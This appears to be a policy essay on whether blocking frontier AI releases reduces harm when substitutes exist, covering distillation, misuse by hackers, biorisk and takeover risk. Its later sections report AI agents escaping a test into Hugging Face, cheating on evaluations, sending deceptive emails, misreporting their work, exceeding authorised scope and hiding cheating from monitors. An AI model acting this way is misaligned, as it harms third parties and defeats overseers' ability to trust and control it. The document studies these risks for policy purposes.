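Kyle Chan told a House committee that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress, and pointed to innovations that Chinese developers have published. An example is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. If Chinese companies use their computing more efficiently than American ones, some of the gain that IFP credits to distillation comes from that efficiency instead. ChinaTalk's author doubts that they are more efficient, because companies with more computing can run more experiments and Chinese efficiency gains also reach American developers.

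Companies differ in how much they depend on distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that large technology companies have their own data and need distillation much less than independent developers do. The post also noted that Anthropic had not caught the large companies distilling, but Anthropic has since accused Alibaba. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, another large technology company, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information, a technology news site, attributed the ban to fear of the White House. A Chinese outlet reported that Zhang also thought distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass Claude. If ByteDance's next models keep pace with those of its Chinese competitors, that will be evidence that the company did not need distillation as much as the estimates imply.

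### Defences against distillation

American developers made distillation harder in the second half of 2026. On 12 October Anthropic said it had cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The measures protect Claude's reasoning, the working it writes before an answer, which Anthropic considers the most valuable data for training a copy. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes limits on moving this reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier to detect attempts to extract it, and charges for blocked requests. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

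KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic itself measured the reported 90 to 99% reduction in attacks, on its own platform. Distillers may have moved to other providers. Many messages could also remain. If the reduction applied equally to messages, which Anthropic does not claim, cutting 180 million by 90% would leave 18 million, more than the volume the company called "industrial-scale" in February.

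Hiding a model's reasoning also leaves much of its work visible. When a programmer uses Claude to write software, most of the file editing and testing happens on the programmer's own machine, where anyone using it can record the sequence of actions. Tests show whether the code works, so a distiller can train on the code and the actions and then continue with its own reinforcement learning. Anthropic's evidence suggests that distillers want this material, since the MiniMax campaign, which accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, concentrated on programming by AI agents. These skills carry over to building exploits, the June order's greatest concern. ChinaTalk also cites research in which models learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from only a question, its answer and a short summary.

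Late in November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow from 3–6 months to about nine months. DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with the new defences. But the US government had also tightened its rules on renting chips abroad, and Zhipu had reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. Nobody has separated the effect of the defences from the effect of the chip restrictions.

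Successful defences would strengthen the case for blocking a release in one way and weaken it in another. Substitutes would arrive later, so a block would keep the capability from misusers for longer. But rivals would also learn less from each release, so holding one back would slow them less.

### A six-month hold

ChinaTalk estimates a nine-month lead, made up of two months in which the leader keeps a finished model to itself and seven months from its release until a rival matches it. The table shows what happens if the leader and every other company at its level hold back their models for six more months.

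| Rival's delay for each month of the hold | Rival matches the model, counting from the original release date | Leader's lead, including unreleased models | Lead of its released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 7 | 9 months | 1 month |
| Half a month | Month 10 | 12 months | 4 months |
| One month | Month 13 | 15 months | 7 months |

The availability argument assumes the first row, in which the substitute arrives in month 7 whatever the regulator does. In the last row, the hold delays the substitute as long as it delays the model. A ChinaTalk article argues for something closer to the last row. If learning from American models puts Chinese developers about six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American companies hold their models for six months longer, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. The article concludes that release delays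 would probably preserve the true gap between American and Chinese developers and might widen it.

The nine-month lead does not shrink in any row of the table, so the conclusion that a hold preserves it requires no estimate of drafting. The leader's engineers can go on using the new model internally. Any widening of the lead depends on how far the rival's schedule slips, which is what researchers know least about. A long hold could also cost the leader revenue for building the next model, and the table does not account for that loss.

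Holding a release can delay a rival by at most the time that drafting was saving it. If drafting saved 6.5 months, a hold of 12 extra months would delay the rival's equivalent only to month 13.5, six weeks after the leader's release. With a hold of 18 months, the rival would publish first.

### Slowing development

A slowdown in development leaves the leader without a better model in reserve. If American companies made no progress for six months and Chinese companies kept their pace, the Americans' nine-month lead would fall to three months. Dario Amodei warns against slowing down by more than the lead. Qian criticises this warning, which assumes that Chinese projects would not slow down in turn.

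To the extent that Chinese developers depend on building on American models, they would slow too, once they had absorbed the models already on sale. Hindustan Times compares them to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison leaves out the capability they develop themselves, which would keep growing. ChinaTalk's author expects limits on computing to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it, partly because each step in capability takes several times more computing than the one before. By IFP's figures, halving American computing would reduce the computing advantage from sixteenfold to eightfold and the expected lead from 13 months to just under 10.

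### An order against one model

The June order covered two models for 18 days, and it did not cover GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. A company that had been distilling Fable 5 could turn to either, and MiniMax's change of target within a day suggests that switching is easy. The order made even less difference to anyone distilling cyberattack capabilities, because Fable 5 passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Someone collecting exploits from Fable 5 would mostly have received answers from Opus 4.8, which was still on sale. An order like this one probably has little effect on rivals' progress. A longer order against a model far ahead of all others could slow them more, particularly in long programming tasks.

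Mythos Preview is the closest case to a test of whether rivals' capability depends on a release. Anthropic never put it on general sale, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched it at building exploits for Chrome about four months after Anthropic announced it. Z.ai evidently did not need public access to Mythos Preview, but it may still have needed American models. Anthropic says Z.ai extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the accusation. If Anthropic is right, the order would have had to cover every leading American model to stop Z.ai from learning this way.

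## What delay and unequal safeguards are worth

The argument that blocking a release is futile because a competitor will match it assumes that a delay like the four-month lag for Mythos Preview's browser exploits is worth little. It also assumes that nearly all misusers would then switch to the competitor's model and do as much damage with it.

### Harm avoided, month by month

Let *h* be the harm that misusers would do each month with a model if its developer released it with its planned safeguards. *L* is the number of months from that release until misusers can get an equivalent. *T* is the number of months over which the regulator counts harm, and *s* is the substitution rate.

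During the lag misusers have no equivalent, so the block avoids all the harm, *h* × *L*. In the remaining *T* − *L* months it avoids only the harm of those who don't switch, *h* × (1 − *s*) × (*T* − *L*). The total is

*h* × [*L* + (1 − *s*)(*T* − *L*)].

The table applies this to a period of two years.

| Lag in months | Substitution rate | Avoided during the lag | Avoided afterwards | Total, out of 24 months' harm |
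|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the only one in which the block avoids no harm, because an equivalent is available from the first day and every misuser uses it. "It already exists" shows that the block is futile only if it means both of those things. "It will exist in months" describes the second row at best, where the block avoids a sixth of the harm. Whether a sixth is a small amount depends on the size of *h*.

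The model assumes that harm is the same every month, that the block lasts for the whole period and that all misusers find the substitute on the same day. Like the simpler formula for premise 2, it counts misusers who don't switch as harmless. It leaves out anything an AI model might do unasked. It also treats the lag as fixed, though a long hold may lengthen it by giving rivals less to learn from.

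Harm is unlikely to be constant. If it starts at zero and rises steadily as criminals learn to use the model, with the same total over two years, the first four months contain only 0.7 months' worth of average harm, and the block in the first row avoids 3 months' worth instead of 6. If it instead starts high and falls steadily to zero as defenders repair their systems, the first four months contain 7.3 months' worth and the block avoids 9.

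Defenders can also use the lag to prepare. In the first row, misusers still do 18 months' worth of harm after the substitute arrives. If defenders cut that harm by a tenth through repairs that only the delay made possible, the block avoids another 1.8 months' worth.

A block shorter than the lag can avoid at most the harm that would have occurred while it was in force. The June 2026 order lasted 18 days, so it avoided at most 0.6 months of harm, or 2.5% of a two-year total.

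### Which models misusers choose

Security companies and AI developers have not measured *s*, but their reports show which models attackers use and how much trouble they take to get them.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, one group used DeepSeek to write exploits and another used it to collect internet addresses and map a company's domains. The researchers gave low cost and weak guardrails as reasons for DeepSeek's popularity. They had seen no incidents involving Moonshot's more powerful Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers to run. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, describes another Chinese-speaking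 attacker who used DeepSeek's models against Asian organisations.

Some of these attackers also used American models. A small Chinese company that sells hacking tools consulted ChatGPT while trying to decrypt a stolen database of Signal messages. Another group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to move around inside the systems of a Taiwanese technology company.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected state hackers, criminals and spyware sellers were among the users, who worked with Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models, and it says safeguards greatly reduce those models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well explain why it found so little misuse,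 but Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of those months, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

These reports support half of premise 2. Attackers do move between models, and experienced ones will accept a weaker model if it has fewer restrictions. Attackers did much of the damage in 2026 with models that no government has proposed to block, so withholding the newest model would have prevented little of that damage. But the reports don't show that attackers could do as much harm with the substitute. The hackers TeamT5 described used DeepSeek to speed up work they already knew how to do. None of them is known to have used it for the long autonomous attacks that made officials worry about Mythos.

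### Why some misusers would not switch

An attacker who turns to another closed model must get and keep an account. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said that Western models are "highly sought-after" but that their guardrails take much more effort to get past. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers buying anonymous premium access through intermediaries, registering accounts automatically, exploiting free trials and replacing accounts as providers close them. The operators of PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that consults Google's Gemini, could change its access keys remotely if defenders blocked the old ones.

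Bans therefore make misuse harder and more expensive, but they don't end it. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, and those were only some of its bans. In one operation described in its September report, criminals stole a customer's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A patient, well-funded group can absorb such interruptions, but someone who is acting on impulse or can't afford a broker may give up.

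Cost also limits who can run open-weight models. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few can pay for the hardware to run it, which would explain why TeamT5 had seen no attacks with it. Renting it from a hosting company is cheaper, but the host can watch for misuse and close accounts.

Lack of skill is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Anthropic's September report describes a hacktivist, several criminals and a state spy who each ran campaigns against many victims. By its account, such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. CyberScoop notes that one of the operations was an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates. The change is partly due to published agent frameworks, such as PentAGI, which automate the steps of an attack for anyone who downloads them. These frameworks let less skilled people get more out of a substitute, so they raise *s*.

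An unreliable substitute also does less harm, though how much less depends on the target. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 run out of 10, and the best closed models succeeded in 6 or 7. At those rates, an attacker who wants a 90% chance of at least one success needs 22 runs with Kimi K3, but only 3 with a model that succeeds in 6 out of 10. The extra failures would matter most against a target that monitors its network, such as a bank.

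### Why others would

People can run open-weight models without an account with the developer, so the developer cannot monitor users or ban them. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), which argues for releasing the most capable models openly, concedes this.

State agencies come closest to *s* = 1. They can pay for hardware, adapt a model to their needs and wait out a ban. If an open-weight model can do what a state agency wants, blocking a closed one will hardly delay the agency.

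A regulator should therefore weight the switching rate, *s*, by the harm each misuser does. Suppose that ten state-backed misusers do 80% of the harm and all switch, while 90 amateurs do the other 20% and only half of them switch. Weighted by harm, *s* is 0.9, but a survey of how many users would switch would put it at 0.55. The weights may be different in biology, where the main worry is that an AI model will help people without expertise.

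Blocking a release can even do harm if the alternatives have weaker safeguards. Anthropic sometimes shares what it learns from disrupted operations with the authorities. If a block drives an attacker from a monitored model to downloaded weights, the authorities lose that information and the attacker no longer faces refusals. This applies only to attackers who would otherwise have used the monitored model, and TeamT5's findings suggest that many Chinese state hackers already prefer to avoid monitored models.

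### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations a head start with Mythos Preview from April 2026. Anthropic imposed this restriction itself, without a government order, but it is the best available evidence on how much a delay helps defenders.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious (high- or critical-severity) flaws in their software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's comparison is useful because the organisation is the same and the software is nearly the same, but it doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of a larger effort.

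Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 22 May it had told their maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The company concluded that progress used to be limited by how fast flaws could be found, but was now limited by people's capacity to check, report and repair them.

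The gap was still wide six months later. Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws on its public dashboard as of 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, including some that nobody had checked, and had issued 629 patches, or about 90 a month since April. At that pace they would need about four more years to deal with the remaining reports, though some of those will turn out to be false alarms. Anthropic adds that users may not have installed the patches.

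Outside observers judge the programme more harshly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by a company that sells information on software flaws, counted 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That was only 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since then. The ledger lists only some of the findings, which may partly explain why the figure is so far below 629.

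VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. Patrick Garrity, a researcher there, takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the count could also be low because defenders found and repaired flaws first, which made them less useful to attackers.

There are also doubts about how many findings are real. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, analysed 34 of Anthropic's reports, rejecting 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rating six as low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic claims that 94% of the findings reviewed by outside firms are valid, but according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), that share includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend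 to fix. Responding to the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details.

Glasswing's results suggest that a delay helps defenders only to the extent that they can fix vulnerabilities during it. Companies that maintain their own code, such as Mozilla, gained a good deal within weeks. Volunteer projects gained much less, and a longer restriction would help them only if more people were available to write patches. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told IT Brew (*Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*) that operators of critical infrastructure find it especially hard to patch, and that it was an open question how much organisations with fewer resources would benefit.

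Defenders also made gains without restricted access. Anthropic reports that customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Defenders' work during the lag did reduce later harm, but the share due to the restriction is unknown, because nobody knows how many of the same flaws the Glasswing partners would have found with public models in the same months.

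### A very large *h*

Biological weapons could cause so much harm that even a short delay would matter. In the best-known estimate, from 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculated that releasing open-weight models that significantly help amateurs make such weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation.

Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 expected deaths a year is an average over possible outcomes, not a prediction for a typical year. Most of it comes from a small chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thought such models would raise the yearly chance of one by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of 0.1% would account for 30,000 deaths, and 100,000 corresponds to about 0.33%. He called the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many people with a little competence would attempt an attack.

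He compares against a world in which nobody publishes the weights of such models and closed models have good safeguards against this use, so his estimate is the value of stopping the whole class of models. The value of blocking one model depends on its place in the sequence of releases. If it would be the first, and another would follow in four months, blocking it avoids a third of a year's expected deaths, about 33,000, even if every misuser then switches to the second model. If an equivalent is already available for download, *L* is zero and blocking avoids only the harm from people who would not switch. At a substitution rate of 0.99, that would still be 1,000 deaths a year. The true number would probably be lower, because the people who fail to find or run an older model are probably also the least able to make a weapon.

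Astral Codex Ten gives reasons to expect less harm at first. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. The post argues that AI will double their effectiveness before it multiplies it by a thousand, and that governments will react strongly to the first deaths. The author admits that attacks may be too rare to give timely warning. If he is right about the early months, harm starts low and rises, and a four-month delay is worth much less than 33,000 lives. But a government that waits for the first deaths can't recall weights people have already downloaded.

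Counting only the deaths and the ordinary benefits, Greenblatt thought releasing such models would do more harm than good. But he also thought open models reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which he put at roughly 30%, because researchers outside the AI companies can study open weights in ways that closed models don't allow, and because open models make the public more aware of what AI can do. He believed this reduction probably outweighs the deaths, so he did not conclude that developers should keep such models closed.

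He would not campaign for release, because he expected it to cause many deaths and was uncertain of the benefit. But he thought that people who worry most about AI takeover should not campaign against release either. He expected release to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or copy and sustain themselves without human help. He thought the benefits of open weights would be much smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models.

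That conclusion depends on a personal estimate of takeover risk and on how much outside research reduces it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could accept the rest of the argument and still favour keeping the weights closed. One reader objected that safety researchers had mostly worked with small open models and hardly used the large ones. If so, developers could keep most of the research benefit by publishing small models and withholding the largest.

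### Replaceable benefits

Greenblatt weighs benefits as well as harms, and the availability argument affects both. The tension that Zack Korman saw in the open letter applies to any block. If other models are perfect substitutes for misusers, legitimate users can switch too. They then lose almost nothing from the block, but premise 4 requires that they lose something.

The same model can express this objection. Let *b* be the monthly benefit to legitimate users and *u* the share of them who would get the same result elsewhere. The block costs them

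*b* × [*L* + (1 − *u*)(*T* − *L*)].

If *u* equals *s*, the brackets for harm and benefit are identical. As long as they are not zero, the block is worthwhile whenever *h* is greater than *b*, meaning the model does more harm than good. The regulator doesn't need to know how good the substitutes are. Availability affects the decision only to the extent that misusers and legitimate users differ in how easily they can switch.

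The signatories of the open letter would say that attackers and defenders do differ, because defenders obey a block and attackers don't. Suppose the lag is four months, *s* is 0.9 and only half of legitimate users find an equal substitute. The block then avoids 6 months' harm and loses 14 months' benefit, so it is worth it only if *h* is more than about 2.3 times *b*.

Attackers can't keep using a closed model after its developer switches it off, but they can turn to stolen accounts or to models that a company's lawyers would not approve. This gives them an advantage over legitimate users in finding a substitute. Where the substitute is another closed model, legitimate users may have the advantage instead. A bank can sign a contract with OpenAI, while a criminal has to buy anonymous access and replace it after each ban. If *u* were 0.95 and *s* 0.5, the same block would avoid 14 months of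 harm and forgo 5 months of benefit.

Legitimate users of open-weight models are probably harder to satisfy with a closed substitute, because many of them adapt the model. According to AI Frontiers, people had shared over 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2025. Users could adapt another open model instead, but they would have to repeat the work.

A developer or regulator can also restrict access while preserving much of the benefit. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to scan its business customers' code. Customers receive the results but can't instruct the model themselves. This raises *u* for defenders without helping attackers much, as long as Anthropic checks that customers submit only their own code.

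Even if every customer finds an equal product on the same day, the blocked company loses their payments to its rivals. That is a serious complaint about fairness, but for society most of the loss is a transfer. A regulator that counted the developer's lost revenue as a cost would have to count its rivals' extra revenue as a benefit. The exception is when the rivals take fewer precautions, because the customers' payments then help fund the next model of a company with weak safeguards and leave the blocked company with less money to protect its own.

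## Risks that come from the model itself

The availability argument starts with a person who wants to do harm and will switch to another tool if a regulator takes one away. Kapoor and colleagues' six steps for estimating marginal risk start from the same scenario.

An AI system can also do damage that nobody asked for. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). Nobody had chosen a tool for that attack, so premise 2, that misusers would switch to a substitute, does not apply. Premise 1 helps little because it compares what models can do.

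### Capability and propensity

If a rival's model is as capable as the blocked one, it could deceive its users, exceed its permissions or resist correction about as effectively. But equal capability doesn't show either model's propensity, meaning how likely it is to do these things unasked.

In a test published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) told several models to take over a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute had set the goal and switched off the models' safeguards, so the test measured capability. The two Astra models got the same result but could still differ greatly in how often they would attack a network without being told to.

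Researchers also need a different kind of scale for propensity. In the formula that CAISI uses to rank models, a more able model is always more likely to succeed. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that a tendency has a suitable range instead, and that a model can fail by having too much of it or too little. They multiply two curves of the kind CAISI uses:

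*P* = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)).

*P* is the probability of success and θ is the strength of the tendency. The suitable range runs from *l* to *u*, *a* sets how sharply the probability of success falls at the edges, and *A* scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. One of the paper's examples is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payouts are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A reckless model takes the 1% chance of $500 and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, even if both can calculate the averages.

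Romero-Alvarado and colleagues raised and lowered propensities such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue in six families of models. They predicted the models' performance better from capability and propensity together than from either alone. These propensities are mild, so the results support the distinction between capability and propensity but do not show how often models deceive people.

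### Measured differences between models

In September 2026, UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed unrequested attacks in 29.2% of simulation runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Help Net Security). The institute's main caveat was that the model might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

Two months earlier, the institute had counted how often models broke the rules of its hacking tests, for example by attacking the test software to get the answer. It published the results in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each model made 475 attempts, and the rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) adds a rate of 7.8% for Claude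 Mythos Preview. With that many attempts, chance could explain the differences between models with similar rates, but probably not the gap between the highest and lowest rates. The automated monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

Mythos Preview had the lowest of these rates, although it was the first model to finish the institute's long simulated attack, The Last Ones. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and concluded that how a developer trains a model has a large influence on whether it cheats. A regulator therefore can't infer a model's propensity to cheat from its capability score or a rival's.

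A capability comparison, such as Anthropic's replication test, can miss risks like the unsanctioned actions Mythos 5 took in testing, which no comparison of exploits could have predicted. In July UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models set up fake GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails. These are counts, not rates, and the researchers traced the actions to a few connected behaviours, so they do not establish that Mythos 5 is eight times worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

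Tests of propensity can also contradict each other. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, which reverses the UK institute's ranking. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI found about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour for Astra as for Sol.

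A critic on the forum LessWrong points out in *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* that only the most serious category fell by half, while the two milder ones barely changed. The critic thinks OpenAI may have trained away particular failures without fixing their cause. That would explain why Astra did well on a test modelled on a known incident and badly on the institute's.

The situation also affects what a model does. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) varied 12 features of the environment in tests of 23 language models. Half of the features were strategic, meaning they related to what a model would gain by breaking the rules. The strategic and non-strategic features explained the models' unsanctioned behaviour about equally well. A percentage from one test is therefore a poor summary of a model's propensity for such behaviour, which is another reason to test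 the model itself under many conditions.

### When ordinary users switch

The availability argument does have a counterpart for harm that nobody intends. If a regulator blocks a model, its customers will give much of their work to another one, which may also do harm unasked. Let *N* be the number of tasks, *x* the rate of harmful acts per task by the blocked model, *y* the rate for its replacement and *u* the share of the work that moves. The block then removes

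*N* × (*x* − *u* × *y*).

Equal capability is evidence about *u*, because customers will readily move to a model that does the work as well, but it isn't evidence about *x* or *y*. If all the work moves, the block doesn't reduce harm when the two rates are equal, and it increases harm when the replacement has the higher rate.

The UK institute's figures imply that moving work from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol would cut unrequested attacks by more than three quarters, while OpenAI's figures imply that it would increase overstepping. Neither test measures the rates in everyday use, but to judge whether a block would help, a regulator would need this kind of comparison, not only a list of models that can write the same exploit.

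### Five systems with a 2% risk each

Some risks are so severe that the main question is whether a catastrophe happens at all. Suppose that developers deploy five AI systems, each with a 2% chance of causing one, and that the failures are independent. The chance that at least one system does so is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

If five systems each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%. Blocking one system lowers it to 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%. That is a reduction of about 1.84 percentage points, or 92% of the blocked system's own 2%. The other 8% is the chance that one of the remaining four would have caused a catastrophe anyway. So under independence, four equally dangerous rivals reduce the block's value only slightly.

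If the failures are fully correlated, all five systems fail together or none does, so the chance of catastrophe is 2% with either five systems or four, and the block does not reduce it. The middle row of the table assumes that half of each system's risk comes from a cause that would affect all five at once.

| Cause of failure | Risk with five systems | Risk with four | Share of the blocked system's risk removed |
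|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each system | 9.6% | 7.8% | 92% |
| Half shared, half separate | 5.9% | 4.9% | 48% |
| Entirely shared | 2% | 2% | 0 |

The last row holds only if the systems are equally dangerous. Suppose the blocked system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other four have a 2% chance each. Even if the failures overlap completely, so that whatever sets off one of the safer systems also sets off all the others, blocking the dangerous one cuts the total risk from 10% to 2%. So evidence that some models are more prone to cause a catastrophe than others supports blocking the more dangerous ones, however closely their failures are linked.

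Correlation also matters less for smaller incidents, such as an agent breaking into a company. Society survives those, so it matters how many occur. Blocking one of five equal systems cuts the expected number by a fifth, whether or not their failures coincide, as long as the other four don't take over its work.

The calculation overstates the benefit of a block in one respect, because it leaves out any harm a system does before its release. According to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт, an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release played the main part in the Hugging Face attack. A ban on releasing models would not have prevented the attack.

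### Shared methods and shared mistakes

Different developers' models may not fail independently, because developers learn from each other's published methods, some train on rivals' outputs, and several may buy the same practice environments. If a flaw in one environment rewards a shortcut, every model trained in it may learn that shortcut.

Testing has common points of failure too. All four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic found in its own records happened in evaluations built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the open internet. A similar error at a firm that tests models for several developers could cause incidents at all of them.

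Developers may also share weaknesses in monitoring. They might ask a model whether it broke any rules, or read the reasoning it writes as it works. AISI found both methods unreliable. Models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Developers that relied on the same two checks would tend to miss the same failures.

Kapoor and colleagues discuss a related danger, that many applications could fail together because they depend on the same AI model. They compare it with Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that affected a great many computers at once because so many used Intel or ARM processors. They present this as a conjecture, and nobody appears to have measured the correlation between catastrophic failures of different developers' models.

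The evidence on minor failures suggests that models fail fairly independently of one another. The kinds of cheating AISI saw varied widely between models, and a single model accounted for nearly all the actions in AISI's July incident. Every model cheated sometimes, which shows a common tendency, but models that each cheat in a tenth of their runs may do so in different situations.

A catastrophe might instead come from a failure of the training that makes models follow instructions. Developers use broadly similar methods for this, and nobody knows whether they will still work on much more capable systems. If they don't, they may fail for everyone who relies on them. The first row of the table is probably more accurate for incidents like those of 2026, but the last row would apply if the common training method failed. In that case, a rule for all developers would do far more good than an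 order against one.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

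According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the same model had become better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope and still have it push through obstacles. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe this kind of balance, in which a model with too little persistence leaves the work undone and one with too much ignores its limits.

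Comparable models were on sale. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day of OpenAI's announcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. Before OpenAI released a replacement in November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it on a general index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI could not have learned from any of this whether GPT-6.1 Astra would overstep its permissions, and it gave its own test results as the reason for holding the model back.

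OpenAI may have had other motives. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week. OpenAI also gave up less than it would have in a recall, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. The decision is a clear example of a developer blocking its own model over propensity, but weak evidence of what the company would do if a block meant losing its best product.

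### "Someone will deploy it anyway"

A defender of a release can accept all this and still reply that if some developer will deploy a dangerous system anyway, one block only postpones the outcome. This reply depends on a forecast that someone will eventually run a system with a dangerous propensity, not on rivals having the same capability today.

A forecast that competitors will release similarly capable systems makes a block pointless only if those systems are also dangerous and a catastrophe from at least one of them is close to certain. If *R* is the probability that at least one of the other systems causes a catastrophe, and the failures are independent, blocking a system with risk *p* lowers the total risk by *p* × (1 − *R*). With four rivals at 2% each, *R* is 7.8%. About 34 such rivals would be needed to bring *R* to 50% and halve the risk reduction from the block.

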